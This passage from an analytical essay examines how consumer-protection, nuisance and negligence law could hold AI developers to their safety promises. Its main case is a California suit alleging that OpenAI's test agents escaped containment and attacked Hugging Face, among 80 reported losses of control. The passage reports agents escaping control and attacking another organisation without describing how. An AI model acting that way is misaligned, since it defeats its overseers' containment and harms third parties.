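The state's deception claim relies on OpenAI's own assurances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state alleges that OpenAI was breaking its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

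The suit makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading statements about safety. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. OpenAI's assurances could be a breach of law only under the first claim, because the nuisance claim could succeed even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

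The complaint's caption and introduction do not cite SB 53, and press reports describe only the unfair competition and nuisance claims. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But Bonta's deception claim does not need SB 53, which bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and a company's framework. The Unfair Competition Law also covers assurances about everyday security.

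Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unlawfully and give up related profits. He is also asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its public benefit corporation. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users. The counting method could therefore affect the total far more than the $2,500 figure, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either.

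Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are cases in which OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations. Bonta's office had served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The complaint says that OpenAI admitted the losses of control to the office but refused to give detailed information about all of them. If so, the investigation revealed a number that the public had not known but left most of the details hidden.

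OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the break-in (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Neither point answers the allegation that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading, though the company may give a fuller answer in court. The case was still at an early stage on 22 November, when Bonta explained in his newsletter why he had sued (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

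Private groups are trying to use the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The plaintiffs, which include the consumer group Public Citizen, want a court order instead of damages. Private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property through the practice they are challenging, which may be difficult for campaign groups. If they can, enforcement will not depend only on whether one state official decides to act.

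The FTC can bring deception cases nationwide. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was investigating AI companies across the industry, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An investigation may end without a case, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. But it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company breaks it. An order requiring a company to follow its published safety policy would make that policy much harder to abandon.

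Deception law can punish a company for claiming to take precautions it does not take, but it does little about a company that openly takes none. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly withdrew its promise to pause. Someone who had relied on that promise might still complain about the company's earlier statements, but the law would not require Anthropic to keep the promise forever.

### Safety standards as evidence of negligence

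Negligence law can make an AI company liable for harm caused by its carelessness, even if no legislature has passed an AI law. The victim must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a foreseeable injury or loss. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law if researchers asked its model to write a computer worm, and the worm escaped their test environment and damaged machines around the world. Two years later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, but they did not cause damage on that scale.

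Courts can use a voluntary safety standard to help decide what reasonable care requires. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If most developers test new models for hacking ability in a sealed environment, a developer that skipped the test would have to explain why. Following the standard helps a company's defence but does not guarantee success, because a court can find that the whole industry's practice was careless.

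Kierans and colleagues illustrate this with a 1932 case in which a court held that a tugboat's owner should have provided a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly lacked them. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. Similarly, if $10 million of tests would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point, they would prevent an expected loss of $20 million. Skipping them would be hard to justify even if every other developer skipped them too.

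On this basis, Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. They count the 2023 White House commitments and the US government's voluntary AI risk framework as evidence of the standard of care. The framework suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. They conclude that many AI companies already appear to be breaching a duty of care because they haven't published such a plan.

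In a negligence case, a judge may consider a voluntary standard without treating every suggestion in it as a legal duty, particularly if few companies follow it. A company's own policy is even weaker evidence of what the whole industry should do, because a careful company may promise more than reasonable care requires. A victim also has no negligence claim until the carelessness has caused harm, so a company that breaks a safety promise without causing harm owes no damages in negligence.

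Negligence law is also poorly suited to the worst accidents. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular model, and that cases can take years and usually settle before judgment. They think negligence law can usefully supplement regulation but not replace it.

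### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

All three routes could discourage companies from making strong promises. Under SB 53, a company that promises ten tests and runs eight has broken the law, while a company that promises five and runs all five has complied. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, because a company basically only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and follow it.

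A weaker promise could still lead to more testing if the company is more likely to keep it. If a company promises ten tests but runs four on average, replacing that pledge with an enforceable promise of five would produce one more test, while an enforceable promise of three would produce one fewer. The objection therefore depends on how much companies reduce their promises.

Two changes soon after SB 53 took effect fit the objection. OpenAI said it would rewrite its framework to state the narrower reading it had given during the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Similarly, in the noncompete experiment described earlier, a prominent clause discouraged some recruiters from taking the job, perhaps because they expected the clause to bind them.

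Neither change is good evidence that the law had an effect. Anthropic said that pausing alone would only help less careful competitors, a reason that would apply without SB 53. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with what a long pause could cost, so avoiding it gave Anthropic little financial reason to drop the promise. OpenAI said it had intended the narrower reading from the start. Companies also made vague promises when they faced no penalties, as in the 2023 White House commitments, which were too vague for Wang and colleagues to score directly.

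A fairer test would track the same clauses in companies' frameworks before and after SB 53. If enforcement led companies to weaken their promises, those covered by the law should have replaced words such as "will" with "may" or "where appropriate" more often than similar developers below its revenue threshold. Researchers would need to include deleted clauses and account for competition and new capabilities, which also affected frameworks during those months.

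Enforcement could also discourage companies from learning about risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that companies may avoid investigating or documenting dangers if they expect victims to use the records against them. The private water system owners who seemed to skip tests had a similar reason to avoid a bad result. Legislators could require particular tests and records, or let a company use thorough documentation as evidence that it took care.

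The best reply to the objection is that the law can set a minimum that companies must meet whatever they promise. SB 53 does this only in part, because it requires developers to publish answers on ten topics but leaves the substance of those answers largely to them. Britain's modern slavery law has the same weakness. The EU's AI Act goes further by imposing duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised.

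The American Enterprise Institute argues that regulation should start with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If a legislature wrote a particular hacking test into law, for example, every model might pass it a year later. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy, and say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

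The law could also set minimum requirements for how companies write their promises, without prescribing the tests themselves. California could require each framework to name the test for every threshold, the result that would trigger safeguards and the person who decides. Companies could then update their tests as models improved, but only before they knew a model's results. If OpenAI's framework had specified how to measure long-range autonomy and whether the safeguards depended on it, OpenAI and the Midas Project would have had much less to dispute.
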